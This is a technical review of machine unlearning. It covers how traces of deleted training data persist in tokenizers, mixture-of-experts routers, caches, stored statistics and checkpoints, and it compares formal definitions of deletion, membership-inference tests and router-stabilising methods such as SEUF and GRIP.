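# Traces of removed data in routers, aggregators, tokenizers, reward models and caches

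## What has to be removed, and where it can remain

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some of its training data. Much of the early interest came from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and California and Canada have comparable laws. But a company that deletes a record from its database may still be running a model that learned from it. Copyright disputes, poisoned training examples and worries about dangerous skills have since become other reasons to remove something from a model.

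Most of this work targets the main network weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and used for most of the model's computation. A deployed system also has auxiliary components, which are parts outside the main weights. Developers fitted some of them to the same data or stored copies of it in them. A trace is anything in an auxiliary component that would be different if the developers had never used the data. In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude that removing data from the model alone does not establish that the deployed system satisfies the removal request.

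### One document in a language-model system

Suppose a developer collects text for a new language model, and the text includes a long forum thread where one unusual username appears thousands of times.

The tokenizer processes the thread first, converting its text into tokens, the words and word fragments on which the model operates. Developers commonly build it with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Strings that are common everywhere become tokens with or without the thread. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) explains that a rare string must occur often enough to be added, and that one dataset can supply the missing occurrences. The username may therefore become a permanent entry in the vocabulary.

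Training then shifts the weights a little with each batch of text so that the model predicts the next token better. Every later update starts from weights that the thread has already shifted. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives this as one reason why deletion is hard. Another is that nobody has an efficient way to measure how a single training point changed the parameters of a deep network.

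If the model is a mixture of experts, its layers contain many sub-networks (the experts), and a small learned layer called the router scores the experts for each token so that only the top few process it. The router is trained along with the rest of the model, so training on the thread also changes the router's parameters. The developer may later train a reward model, a separate network that predicts how highly people would rate a response, and use its scores to train the language model further. If human raters compared answers that drew on the thread, the reward model learned from it too.

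Some systems have other parts that can retain traces of removed data. An aggregator combines the outputs of several models, either by a fixed rule or by a learned function. Some normalization layers keep running averages of their activations from training. Checkpoints are saved copies of the weights, and each one preserves whatever training had put in them by then.

After release, the thread can also survive as a plain copy. A retrieval index stores documents so that the system can look up relevant passages and add them to the prompt. A key-value cache stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so the model doesn't have to process it again. Each cache entry depends on the tokens before it, so cutting the thread out of the middle of a cached prompt leaves every later entry contaminated, as *KVEraser* (2026) explains. The test suite *KV-Repurpose* (2026) accidentally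 showed this effect when it cached only the text that followed a person's name, and the model could still occasionally produce the name when it reused the cache.

### Lineage, and what counts as removal

The idea that a deletion has to reach all these places is as old as the term "machine unlearning". *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to a 2015 conference paper, Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. Cao and Yang start by observing that data keeps producing more data, including backups, statistics, selected features, models and recommendations. They call the whole network of data, computations and derived data the lineage, and they require a forgetting system to revert a record's effects throughout it.

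One of Cao and Yang's test cases is Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript. Zozzle first runs a statistical test to pick the features that best separate malicious programs from harmless ones, then fits a classifier on those features. To forget a sample, Cao and Yang update the counts used for feature selection, choose the features again, and then correct the classifier. If they had corrected only the classifier, the deleted sample would still have influenced which features the detector uses. A language model depends on its tokenizer in much the same way, because the tokenizer is built from data before the main training begins. Unlike deep networks trained by gradient descent, both stages of Zozzle depend on the data only through counts, so subtracting a sample took less than a second, while retraining took over a day.

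The forget set is the data whose influence has to be removed, and the retain set is the training data that stays. The retrained reference is a system trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Cao and Yang measured completeness as the share of test inputs on which the unlearned and retrained systems give the same prediction. Exact unlearning, a later and stricter standard, requires a procedure that produces the same distribution of models as retraining would. The definition uses distributions because training is random. Two runs on identical data, with different starting weights and batch orders, produce different final weights, so a mismatch in weights doesn't show that unlearning failed. Approximate unlearning tolerates some gap between the distributions. A few approximate methods have a proven bound on that gap, but most methods for deep networks are supported only by test results.

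The reference matters because the correct score on questions about the forget set is often above zero. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper about the overuse of the word "unlearning", point out that a retrained model may still answer such a question if the same fact appears elsewhere in the retain set. A model that refuses every such question differs from the reference. Similarly, if other forums mention the user often enough, the username would be in the vocabulary even without this thread, so its token is not a trace of the thread. Checking this requires rebuilding the tokenizer as well as retraining the network, because if the retrained model reuses the old tokenizer, both models in the comparison share any trace in it.

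### Four kinds of residue

People who say that deleted data has "survived" may mean any of four things, and a test for one can easily miss another.

Removed content may still be recoverable. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned a small language model, Phi-1.5, on a standard unlearning benchmark, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of the data. Given the first half of a deleted passage, the new model completed the second half word for word in 0.4% of cases, compared with 10.1% for the old model. An attacker who has both models can push the new model's predictions in the direction in which the old model's differ, which raised the rate to 22.4%. The deletion was exact, and the leak came from comparing the new model with a saved copy of the old one.

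The use of a text in training can remain detectable even when its content can no longer be recovered. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, give the example of "davidjl", a string from a Reddit user's data that appears as a token in OpenAI's tokenizers. The token suggests where the training text came from, but nobody can reconstruct a post from it.

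Deleted data can also continue to influence a system's behaviour. A member of Cao and Yang's laboratory lent a laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!". The owner kept getting news about the show on their phone even after deleting the search record, because the recommendation system was still using what it had derived from that record.

The last possibility is suppression, in which the system stops displaying some knowledge but still stores it. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) studied an image classifier with a backdoor. Poisoned training images had taught it to give the attacker's chosen label whenever a trigger appeared. Editing one layer cut the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, but earlier layers still stored the trigger, and the attack returned after one to ten steps of further training. When the edit was at the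 last layer, one step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images was enough to restore the attack, while its success rate stayed near zero in a classifier that had never had the backdoor. The paper also proves that no test of outputs can rule suppression out. For any model, one can construct another that gives identical outputs on every input but whose hidden layer also carries all the old features, connected to the output by weights of zero. Suppression is also common in practice, according to *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, 2026), which examined 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers and, for most of them, could restore much of the "forgotten" information by steering features inside the network.

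### Measuring membership

Membership inference is a test that estimates whether given data was in a model's training set. The simplest version uses the model's error on an example, since models tend to make smaller errors on data they trained on. Stronger versions train reference models, some with the example and some without, and check which group the target model resembles. Both produce a score, and the tester flags everything above a threshold as a member. The true-positive rate is the share of members that are flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that are flagged.

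The AUC (area under the curve) sums up performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here are two invented tests, each applied to four members and four non-members:

| Test | Members' scores | Non-members' scores | AUC | Members flagged with no false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 | 10/16 = 0.625 | 2 of 4 |
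| B | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.35 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 10/16 = 0.625 | 0 of 4 |

Under both tests, the member scores higher in ten of the sixteen possible pairs of a member and a non-member. With test A, a threshold of 0.75 identifies two members and flags no non-members, which is a true-positive rate of 50% at a false-positive rate of 0%. With test B, a non-member has the highest score, so any threshold that identifies a member also flags a non-member. In a realistic sample, the tester would fix the false-positive rate at, for example, 1%, which allows ten mistakes per thousand non-members, and report how many members the test finds.

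Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue that privacy attacks should be judged by how many members they identify at a low false-positive rate. On their image classifier, the simple error-based test was right 60% of the time but found no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Newer attacks show a milder version of the same gap. The attack in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reaches an average AUC of 0.826, but on one of its datasets it identifies only 2.6% of members at that same false-positive rate.

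It is also hard to detect whether a large model was trained on a given example when nobody has tried to remove it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to run one of the strongest known attacks, and its AUC stayed below 0.7 on models that had seen each example once. Repetition makes detection easier, and the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when they trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. An AUC near 0.5, which is chance level, is therefore weak evidence that a deletion worked unless the same test scored well beforehand.

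### Direct and indirect evidence

Measuring a component after a deletion gives direct evidence of what survives. If an experiment shows that a component leaks its training data but doesn't delete anything, the evidence is indirect, because we have to infer that the data would survive a deletion. Much of the literature on auxiliary components offers only indirect evidence.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues fitted 256 small linear classifiers, deleted a random tenth of the data from each by a method that matches retraining exactly, and ran a membership test. With access to only the new classifier, the test did no better than chance. With access to both the old and new classifiers, it reached an AUC of 0.953 when 250 records were deleted at once and 0.9998 when a single record was deleted. They deliberately chose classifiers that overfit, to ensure there was something to leak, so these AUCs are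 probably towards the high end.

Tong and colleagues' experiments give only indirect evidence that traces survive deletion, because they didn't delete any data. They trained tokenizers with and without particular datasets and tried to infer from the vocabulary which datasets had been used. Their best attack reached an AUC of 0.771 against a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. If an unlearning method changes only the network weights, the tokenizer file stays identical, so the leak should remain. Survival is harder to infer for a router. A method that alters the layers feeding the router also alters the router's inputs, and the same router parameters may then send tokens to different experts, so a leak measured before unlearning is weak evidence of its size afterwards.

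### Removing data and removing a capability

Everything so far assumes a definite forget set, but many requests don't have one. For example, a developer may want a model to stop being able to help with building a bomb, and no list of documents defines that ability. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for deletions with a forget set, because the other kind of request depends on a policy choice. Someone has to decide whether the model should lose only the step-by-step instructions or a good deal of chemistry as well.

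A method can achieve either of the two aims without the other. Yoon and colleagues consider a model trained on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without permission. If a model retrained without the traces is worse at mathematics in general, a faithful deletion has to make the original model worse too, and refusing to repeat the traced solutions is not enough. If the retrained model is just as good, the skill should stay. In the backdoor experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues assumed that the defender had found only 10% of the poisoned images. Retraining on everything else left the attack working 76% to 100% of the time. This correctly deletes those images but fails to remove the backdoor, because the other 90% of the poisoned images were still in the retain set.

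Which auxiliary components matter also depends on the aim. The username in the vocabulary is a trace of the forum thread, so a request to delete the thread has to deal with it. The token hardly matters for a request to remove a capability, because it gives nobody any skill. A search index of lawfully obtained laboratory protocols matters for that request, because it can put the knowledge back in the prompt of a model whose weights have lost it.

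## Definitions of deletion that include the stored state

Suppose a company retrains a model perfectly after a deletion request but forgets to update an average it computed from the old data. Whether the company has kept its promise depends on which definition of unlearning it promised to meet. The most common definition compares only the models, not anything else the company stores.

### The usual definition

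Let S be the full training set and U the forget set, so that S∖U is the retain set. A is the training procedure. Ā is the unlearning procedure, which takes the deletion request and the trained model A(S) and produces an updated model. Together they achieve (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set M of possible models,

Pr[Ā(U, A(S)) ∈ M] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S∖U) ∈ M] + δ

and the inequality also holds with the two probabilities swapped. M can stand for anything an observer might check, such as "the model approves this loan application". If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105. When a retrained model would approve the loan with probability 50%, the unlearned model has to approve it with a probability between about 45% and 55%, give or take the small allowance δ. Setting both numbers to zero gives exact unlearning.

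The formula comes from differential privacy, a property of algorithms whose output distribution barely changes when one person's record changes. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) contains an early version for removing a single record. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) still defines unlearning by the trained model's distribution alone.

An unlearning procedure usually needs some stored information to be faster than retraining. Sekhari and colleagues explicitly included this information in a 2021 version of the definition, which *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) restates. They write it as T(S), and it can be any statistic of the data or even the whole dataset. The unlearning procedure takes T(S) as an input, but the definition's inequality compares only the models it outputs, so a company could satisfy the inequality and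 still leave T(S) unchanged on its disks.

The same formula can also cover more than the weights. *Hard to Forget* (2021), a paper on attacks against certified removal, counts metadata as part of the model to keep the notation short. Readers therefore can't infer much about auxiliary components from an (ε, δ) guarantee until the developer specifies what "the model" includes.

### Comparing everything the system saves

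Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, distinguish between a guarantee for what a system publishes and a guarantee for everything it saves. They call the second, stronger guarantee perfect unlearning. After each deletion request, their algorithm runs a few more steps of gradient descent from the previous model on the updated data. The result differs slightly from a retrained model, so the algorithm adds random noise to hide the difference before publishing.

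If the company saves the copy without noise for the next update, the published model meets the guarantee but the saved one may not. Both meet it if the company saves only the noisy copy, but the next update then starts further from the best solution and needs more steps. For strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, this extra work is small, growing with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of requests. Neel and colleagues could not obtain a useful perfect algorithm for losses that are convex but not strongly convex, and the losses of deep networks are not convex.

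Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, define a standard called deletion-compliance. They compare a world where Alice gives a company her data and later deletes it with a world where she never contacted the company. The company's memory, together with everything other people received from it, must look nearly the same in both. The standard therefore covers easily overlooked traces, such as a gap between stored files that may reveal the size of a deleted one. Garg and colleagues recommend history-independent data structures, whose layout in memory reveals only their current contents.

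Deletion-compliance rules out a public forum, because once Bob has read Alice's post, the world can't look as if she had never written it. *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (2022) relaxes the standard to let a company keep whatever someone could reconstruct from what other people have already seen. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, object that this is too weak, because it would let a forum keep any post that somebody had read. Their own definition, deletion-as-control, requires that the company's saved state after a deletion be explainable by its dealings with everyone except Alice. The company may therefore keep Bob's repost of her message but must remove her original.

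Cohen and colleagues constrain the saved state as well as future outputs because a company whose outputs are all clean could still break the guarantee later by publishing its old state.

### System-aware unlearning

Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, apply this idea to machine learning. They define the state-of-system, I(S, U), as everything a system has saved after it trains on S and processes the deletion of U. This includes the model, stored records, intermediate models and auxiliary statistics. An algorithm achieves system-aware (ε, δ)-unlearning if every dataset S has a subset S′ such that, for every forget set U and every set F of possible states,

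Pr[I(S, U) ∈ F] ≤ e^ε · Pr[I(S′∖U, ∅) ∈ F] + δ

and the swapped inequality also holds. The symbol ∅ means that there was no deletion request. In other words, the company's storage after the deletion must look as if the company had started with S′∖U and never received a request. The same S′ has to work for every possible U.

When S′ = S, this is the usual definition if the state is only the model, and perfect unlearning if the state includes everything saved.

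The freedom to choose a smaller S′ reduces the work deletion requires. In a simplified version of Lu and colleagues' example, a developer has a million records, trains on the first 1,000 and throws the rest away. Someone asks the developer to delete record 500. Under the usual definition, the new model has to match one trained on the first 1,000 of the remaining records. That set includes record 1,001, which the developer no longer has. Under the system-aware definition, S′ is the original 1,000 records, and the developer only has to retrain on the other 999. If deletion requests are spread evenly over the million records, 99.9% of the requests require no work.

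Lu and colleagues build a practical algorithm for linear classifiers on this principle. It goes through the records in order and keeps one only if those already kept contain little information about its direction in the data. When someone deletes a kept record, the algorithm subtracts that record's contribution and refits the classifier. The number of stored records grows more slowly than the dataset. This would be impossible under the usual definition, for which Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved in 2025 that exact unlearning of linear classifiers requires storing the entire dataset. In tests with 80,000 deletions, the algorithm was much faster than full retraining and used much less memory, with comparable accuracy.

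However, the choice of S′ can itself be a trace. If the deleted records influenced that choice, S′∖U can reveal more about them than the full retain set does, although Lu and colleagues argue that it never does. Suppose a dataset contains two harmless records, a and b, and Alice's medical test result. The company keeps only a if her result is positive and only b if it is negative. Her record isn't in storage, so her deletion request changes nothing, and the system can satisfy the definition exactly. Yet anyone who knows the rule can learn her result by checking which record is left. The full retain set wouldn't reveal it, because it contains both a and b whatever her result is.

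### A perfect model with an old average

Suppose the company that forgot to update an average had trained its model on four people aged 30, 40, 50 and 80. It also stored the number of people, 4, and their mean age, 50, to fill in missing ages in future records. The 80-year-old asks for deletion. The company erases the record and retrains the model from scratch on the other three people, but doesn't update the two statistics. If it had never had the record, it would have stored a count of 3 and a mean of 40.

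The model meets the usual definition with ε = δ = 0. But anyone who obtains the company's storage can recover the deleted age, because 4 × 50 − (30 + 40 + 50) = 80.

The system fails the system-aware definition for every choice of S′. When nobody has requested a deletion, the stored count of 4 has to match the size of S′, so S′ must contain all four people. After the deletion, the company's stored values of 4 and 50 would have to match 3 and 40, but they don't. Neither pair of numbers is random, so raising ε doesn't help.

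The result under some definitions could change if the company had published the count and mean before the deletion:

| Definition | What has to look right | Statistics kept private | Statistics already published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual (ε, δ) definition | The model | Passes | Passes |
| Perfect and system-aware unlearning | Everything saved | Fails | Fails |
| Deletion-compliance | Everything saved, and what others received | Fails | Fails |
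| *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* | Everything saved, except what others could reconstruct | Fails | Passes |
| Deletion-as-control | Everything saved, given what others sent | Fails | Fails |

### How hidden state can leak through later releases

Chourasia and Shah (2023) argue in *Forget Unlearning* that old statistics a company keeps private can still leak through what it publishes. They prove that, for any ε above zero, some algorithm meets the usual guarantee at every release and yet eventually reveals a deleted record. In their setting, the adversary sees only what the company publishes after the deletion but can watch indefinitely, and the deletion requests are fixed in advance. Requests that react to earlier releases cause a separate problem, which *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) addresses and which matters most for ensembles.

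In their construction, a company repeatedly publishes how many records in its database have some yes-or-no property, such as a disease. Each edit replaces one record with another. The company secretly stores the current count, the number of replaced records that had the property, and the number of edits so far. After edit j, it publishes

current count + (replaced records with the property ÷ j) + random noise.

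A retrained system would publish only the current count plus noise. The middle term is always between 0 and 1, and the noise follows a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, so the middle term changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Every release therefore meets the guarantee with δ = 0.

Chourasia and Shah compare two histories that are identical except for whether one deleted record had the property. If the record was deleted at edit i, the centres of release j in the two histories differ by 1/j for every j ≥ i. The likelihood of release j under one history is therefore at most e^(ε/j) times its likelihood under the other. The noise in each release is independent, so these factors multiply and their exponents add up to ε(1/i + 1/(i+1) + …). This sum grows without limit, and Chourasia and Shah conclude that the adversary can eventually identify the record.

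The conclusion doesn't follow from that sum, because the sum assumes the noise is always as revealing as possible. The typical evidence from release j shrinks in proportion to 1/j², and those terms add up to a finite total. If ε is 1 and the deletion happened at edit 100, an adversary choosing between two equally likely histories would be right less than 53% of the time, even after infinitely many releases.

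To fix the construction, suppose the company stores a 1 if the deleted record had the property and a 0 if it didn't, and adds that number to every later release. The shift is still at most 1, so each release still meets the guarantee, but it no longer fades. An adversary who knows the current count can subtract it and average out the noise. With ε = 0.1, they would guess the stored number correctly about 52% of the time after one release, 87% after 1,000 and 99.98% after 10,000. To cover every deleted record, the company could weight the stored numbers by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which keeps the total shift below 1.

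This shows that a guarantee for each release doesn't limit what a series of releases reveals. It doesn't show that existing algorithms leak this way, since the company in the construction deliberately preserves the deleted information. Chourasia and Shah say that Neel and colleagues' algorithm can't be trusted when it keeps secret state, but for strongly convex losses, a deleted record's influence on the secret copy fades quickly as updates continue, because two runs of gradient descent on the same data move closer together at every step. A mean that the company never recalculates is more like the repaired construction, because it could shift every later model that uses it to fill in missing ages.

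Chourasia and Shah's remedy is to forbid hidden state, so each new model may depend only on the previous published model and the current data. Under this rule, if the requests are fixed in advance, later models can't contain more information about a deleted record than the first model released after its deletion.

### Whether the stricter definitions ask too much

Definitions of deletion that include the stored state may demand too much in some cases. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their definition, deletion-compliance, forbids a company from even remembering that it deleted something, which may be unnecessarily strong. A company that keeps a log of deletion requests would violate it, even if the log contained none of the deleted data. Someone who can only query a model learns nothing from an old mean left in storage if no later computation uses it. The mean becomes a risk if an intruder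 or employee gets into the storage, or if the company uses it again. Neel and colleagues say that secret state requires additional trust in the security of the training system. An auditor would also need access to the storage to check that state.

The work needed to comply varies a lot between components. The company with the old mean can correct it with arithmetic, (4 × 50 − 80) ÷ 3 = 40, so there is little reason to accept even a small risk. Replacing a language model's tokenizer takes far more work because the model was trained with the old vocabulary.

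Differential privacy is another way to comply, since Garg and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues both show that a sufficiently noisy result may not need an update after a deletion. If the company had stored only a count with Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, a count based on four people would be nearly indistinguishable from one based on three. The company would have to discard the exact count and accept the error. The protection also weakens as more people leave, because the bound on the difference grows from e^ε after one deletion to e^(kε) after k deletions. The company would eventually have to compute the count again.

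## What unlearning does to a mixture-of-experts router

Training fits the router together with the rest of the model, so a company can't subtract a document from it the way it can subtract a record from a stored mean. Unlearning usually adjusts the router through more training. This can make the model fail questions about the forget set by sending them to different experts, while the experts that stored the answers stay largely unchanged. Dense models don't have this problem because they use all their parameters for every token.

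### How a router selects experts

When a token reaches a mixture-of-experts layer, the model represents it as a vector x, a list of d numbers. The router is a matrix Θ with one row of d numbers for each expert. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, describe the layer in three steps:

1. Score every expert by multiplying its row with the token's vector: sⱼ = Θⱼ · x.
2. Keep the set S of the k experts with the highest scores.
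3. Add up the outputs fⱼ(x) of those experts, weighted by a softmax over their scores: y = Σ wⱼ fⱼ(x), where wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) ÷ Σ exp(sᵢ), and both sums run over S only.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0, and k is 2. The first two experts process the token, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If an update raises the third score from 0.9 to 1.1, the third expert replaces the second, with a weight of 0.29. A small change to the router can therefore replace a large block of computation. Some models apply the softmax to all the scores before step 2, which changes the weights but not the selection, because a softmax preserves their order.

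### Two ways to lower the forget loss

Most unlearning methods for language models minimize forget loss + λ × retain loss. The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, the retain loss falls as it gets better on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them. The simplest method, gradient ascent, uses only the forget loss. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set.

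Training can lower the forget loss in two ways. It can change the experts that process the forget set until they no longer give the right answers, or it can change the router so that it sends tokens from the forget set to experts that never learned the answers.

Zhu and colleagues argue that changing the router is easier than changing the experts because a single linear map controls every expert in the layer. One of the models they tested, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 48 layers with 128 experts each and vectors of 2,048 numbers. Its routers together have 12.6 million parameters, about 0.04% of the model. They also observed larger gradients for the routers than for the experts, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Their optimizer, AdamW, divides each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients, so a larger gradient doesn't necessarily produce a larger change.

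Once the routing starts to change, the change can reinforce itself. An expert receives gradients only from tokens that the router sends to it. If the router starts sending the forget set's tokens to other experts, the expert that stored the knowledge stops receiving the forget gradient, and further unlearning damages those other experts instead.

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues were the first to document this movement, which they call expert selection shift, in *SEUF* (2024). When they fed hazardous text from a forget set to DeepSeek-V2-Lite, about 6 to 9 of the 64 experts in each layer processed most of the tokens. As they ran gradient ascent, the overlap between the original expert selection and the current one fell steadily.

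They also tested gradient ascent when it could change only some parts of a model. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP and general ability with MMLU, which covers academic subjects. Both are multiple-choice tests with four answers per question, so guessing scores about 0.25.

| Parts trained | Qwen1.5-MoE: WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE: MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
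| None (original model) | 0.419 | 0.598 | 0.380 | 0.550 |
| Routers and experts | 0.295 | 0.339 | 0.246 | 0.315 |
| Routers only | 0.253 | 0.298 | 0.238 | 0.332 |
| Experts only | 0.254 | 0.324 | 0.260 | 0.344 |

Training only the routers cut Qwen's WMDP accuracy from 0.419 to 0.253, which is chance level. The experts' weights did not change, so they still contained whatever information they had about the subject. A developer who looked only at the WMDP score would conclude that the unlearning had worked.

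But the new routing also hid most of Qwen's general ability, and its MMLU score fell from 0.348 above guessing to 0.048 above it. The result shows that changing the routing is enough to produce a perfect forgetting score. Training only the experts gave similar scores, so unlearning may not rely on the router when it can change the whole model.

### Why freezing the router is not enough

Training only the experts and keeping Θ fixed still changes the vectors that earlier layers pass to the router.

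For example, take a router that picks one of two experts, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). A token with the vector (0.6, 0.5) gets scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and goes to the first expert. If unlearning in an earlier layer shifts the vector to (0.5, 0.6), the same router sends the token to the second expert. Zhuang and colleagues found that the selection of experts kept shifting even when they held the routers fixed.

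To measure the shift, Zhu and colleagues define routing stability as the average Jaccard similarity between the experts selected before and after unlearning:

stability = number of experts in both selections ÷ number of experts in at least one.

If a layer selects six experts before and six after, with two in common, the two selections include ten different experts, so the stability is 2/10 = 0.2. The measure falls quickly because each replacement reduces the number of shared experts and increases the total number of different experts. In a model that selects eight experts, replacing one gives 7/9 = 0.78, and replacing four gives 4/12 = 0.33. Two random selections of eight from 128 have an average stability of about 0.03. The measure ignores the weights, so it can be 1 even if the same experts contribute in different proportions before and after.

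Zhu and colleagues ran RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the model's internal vectors for the forget set towards a random direction. With no constraint on the router, stability was 0.43. Freezing the router raised stability only to 0.57 and lowered MMLU accuracy from 0.35 to 0.32.

They compute stability on the retain set, whereas Zhuang and colleagues tracked overlap on the forget set. Retain-set stability measures whether the router still sends text that should be unaffected to its usual experts, which matters for general ability. It doesn't directly measure whether unlearning has moved the forget set's tokens away from the experts that encode the answers.

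Routing on retained text also shifts in much smaller mixtures. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Facts to Personas*, fine-tuned a language model to imitate 15 characters, using three small trainable experts per layer on top of frozen weights. When they used gradient difference to remove two characters, the routing for the other 13 changed across many layers. The experts also overlapped so much that forcing the model to use any one of them barely affected its output. A model like this may have no single expert that holds the material to be removed.

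### Holding the routing in place

Zhuang and colleagues' method, SEUF, assumes that changing one expert is enough for unlearning. It runs a sample of the forget set through the model, finds the expert with the highest average router weight, and trains only that expert and its router. An added penalty, the anchor loss, grows as the router's output moves away from a target of 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the others. On Qwen1.5-MoE, adding SEUF to gradient ascent raised MMLU from 0.339 to 0.501 and left WMDP accuracy almost unchanged at 0.299. The choice of expert matters, since SEUF with RMU reached a WMDP accuracy of 0.254, compared with 0.351 for a randomly chosen expert.

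A penalty discourages the routing from moving but can't prevent it. GRIP, the method of Zhu and colleagues, instead filters the router's updates as they happen. Let u be the change that the unlearning method proposes for expert j's row. GRIP imposes two conditions on the retain set:

- For every retained token that originally selected expert j, the change must leave the score the same: u · x = 0.
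- For every other retained token, the change may raise expert j's score, but not enough to put it among the top k.

The first condition restricts u to the null space of those tokens' vectors, the set of changes that don't affect their scores. Suppose a retained token that selected expert j has the vector x = (1, 2), and the proposed update is u = (3, 1). This would raise the score by 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. GRIP subtracts the part of u that points along x, which is (1, 2), and keeps (2, −1), which changes the score by 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. In a real model, the retained tokens that select a given expert typically span only about 50 of the 2,048 dimensions, so most directions remain available for u.

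For the second condition, suppose the lowest-scoring selected expert scores 1.4 and expert j scores 0.9. The update may raise expert j's score by up to 0.5, minus a small safety margin. Together, the conditions preserve the selection because the selected experts keep their scores and no other expert can overtake them. A stricter version that fixed every score for every retained token had a stability of 0.96 but left WMDP accuracy at 0.38, so it prevented much of the forgetting.

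GRIP enforces the conditions only on the current batch, because checking every retained token at every step would take too long. For the second condition, it repeatedly samples a token and corrects the update if it breaks the limit. This makes training take 1.71 times as long, and the conditions aren't guaranteed to hold for tokens outside the batch. The vectors also drift as unlearning changes earlier layers.

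GRIP's second variant waits until the drift has stopped. It runs the unlearning method with no constraint and then repairs each router once. Let X hold the retained tokens' vectors at some layer before unlearning, and X̃ their vectors afterwards. If Θ̃ is the router after unlearning, GRIP looks for a correction Δ that restores the original scores:

(Θ̃ + Δ)X̃ = ΘX.

There are usually more tokens than dimensions, so an exact solution may not exist. GRIP therefore uses the least-squares solution, Δ = ΘXX̃⁺ − Θ̃, where X̃⁺ is a regularized pseudo-inverse of X̃. This variant increases training time by a factor of only 1.21. If the restored scores in some layer aren't close enough to the originals, the developer should use the first variant for that layer.

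Zhu and colleagues combined both variants with four unlearning methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B: gradient difference, RMU, a KL method and NPO. The KL method adds a penalty to gradient ascent when predictions on the retain set differ from the original model's. NPO treats the forget set as answers to avoid. Each cell below gives routing stability followed by MMLU accuracy, which was about 0.70 before unlearning.

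| Unlearning method | No constraint | With SEUF | With GRIP during training | With GRIP after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.21 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.44 | 0.94 / 0.51 | 0.99 / 0.55 |
| KL | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.89 / 0.49 | 0.94 / 0.58 | 1.00 / 0.59 |
| NPO | 0.45 / 0.48 | 0.91 / 0.53 | 0.97 / 0.62 | 0.99 / 0.59 |
| RMU | 0.43 / 0.35 | 0.89 / 0.58 | 0.96 / 0.65 | 0.99 / 0.66 |

GRIP raised stability from between 0.21 and 0.45 to at least 0.94. For a model that selects eight experts, a stability of 0.21 means it keeps roughly three of them, while 0.94 is equivalent to replacing one expert in about a quarter of selections.

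The comparison of MMLU scores is mostly fair, because Zhu and colleagues trained each version until it had forgotten roughly the same amount. Accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP ended between 0.24 and 0.29, except for NPO without GRIP, which stalled at 0.33 to 0.34. GRIP also stabilized the routing on MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted news articles, but gradient difference destroyed most of the knowledge the model was meant to keep on that benchmark, with or without GRIP.

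### Restoring the original expert choice

The experts may still have the knowledge even when stability is high and the WMDP score is low. To check, Zhu and colleagues recorded which experts the original model selected for each hazardous question, then forced the unlearned model to use them. If unlearning had only sent the question to different experts, the model should answer correctly again. They ran the test on a model unlearned with RMU, using only questions whose routing had shifted, since forcing changes nothing for the rest.

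| Version | Accuracy with its own routing | Accuracy with the original routing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU with no constraint | 0.26 | 0.37 | 11 points |
| RMU with SEUF | 0.25 | 0.33 | 8 points |
| RMU with GRIP during training | 0.24 | 0.27 | 3 points |

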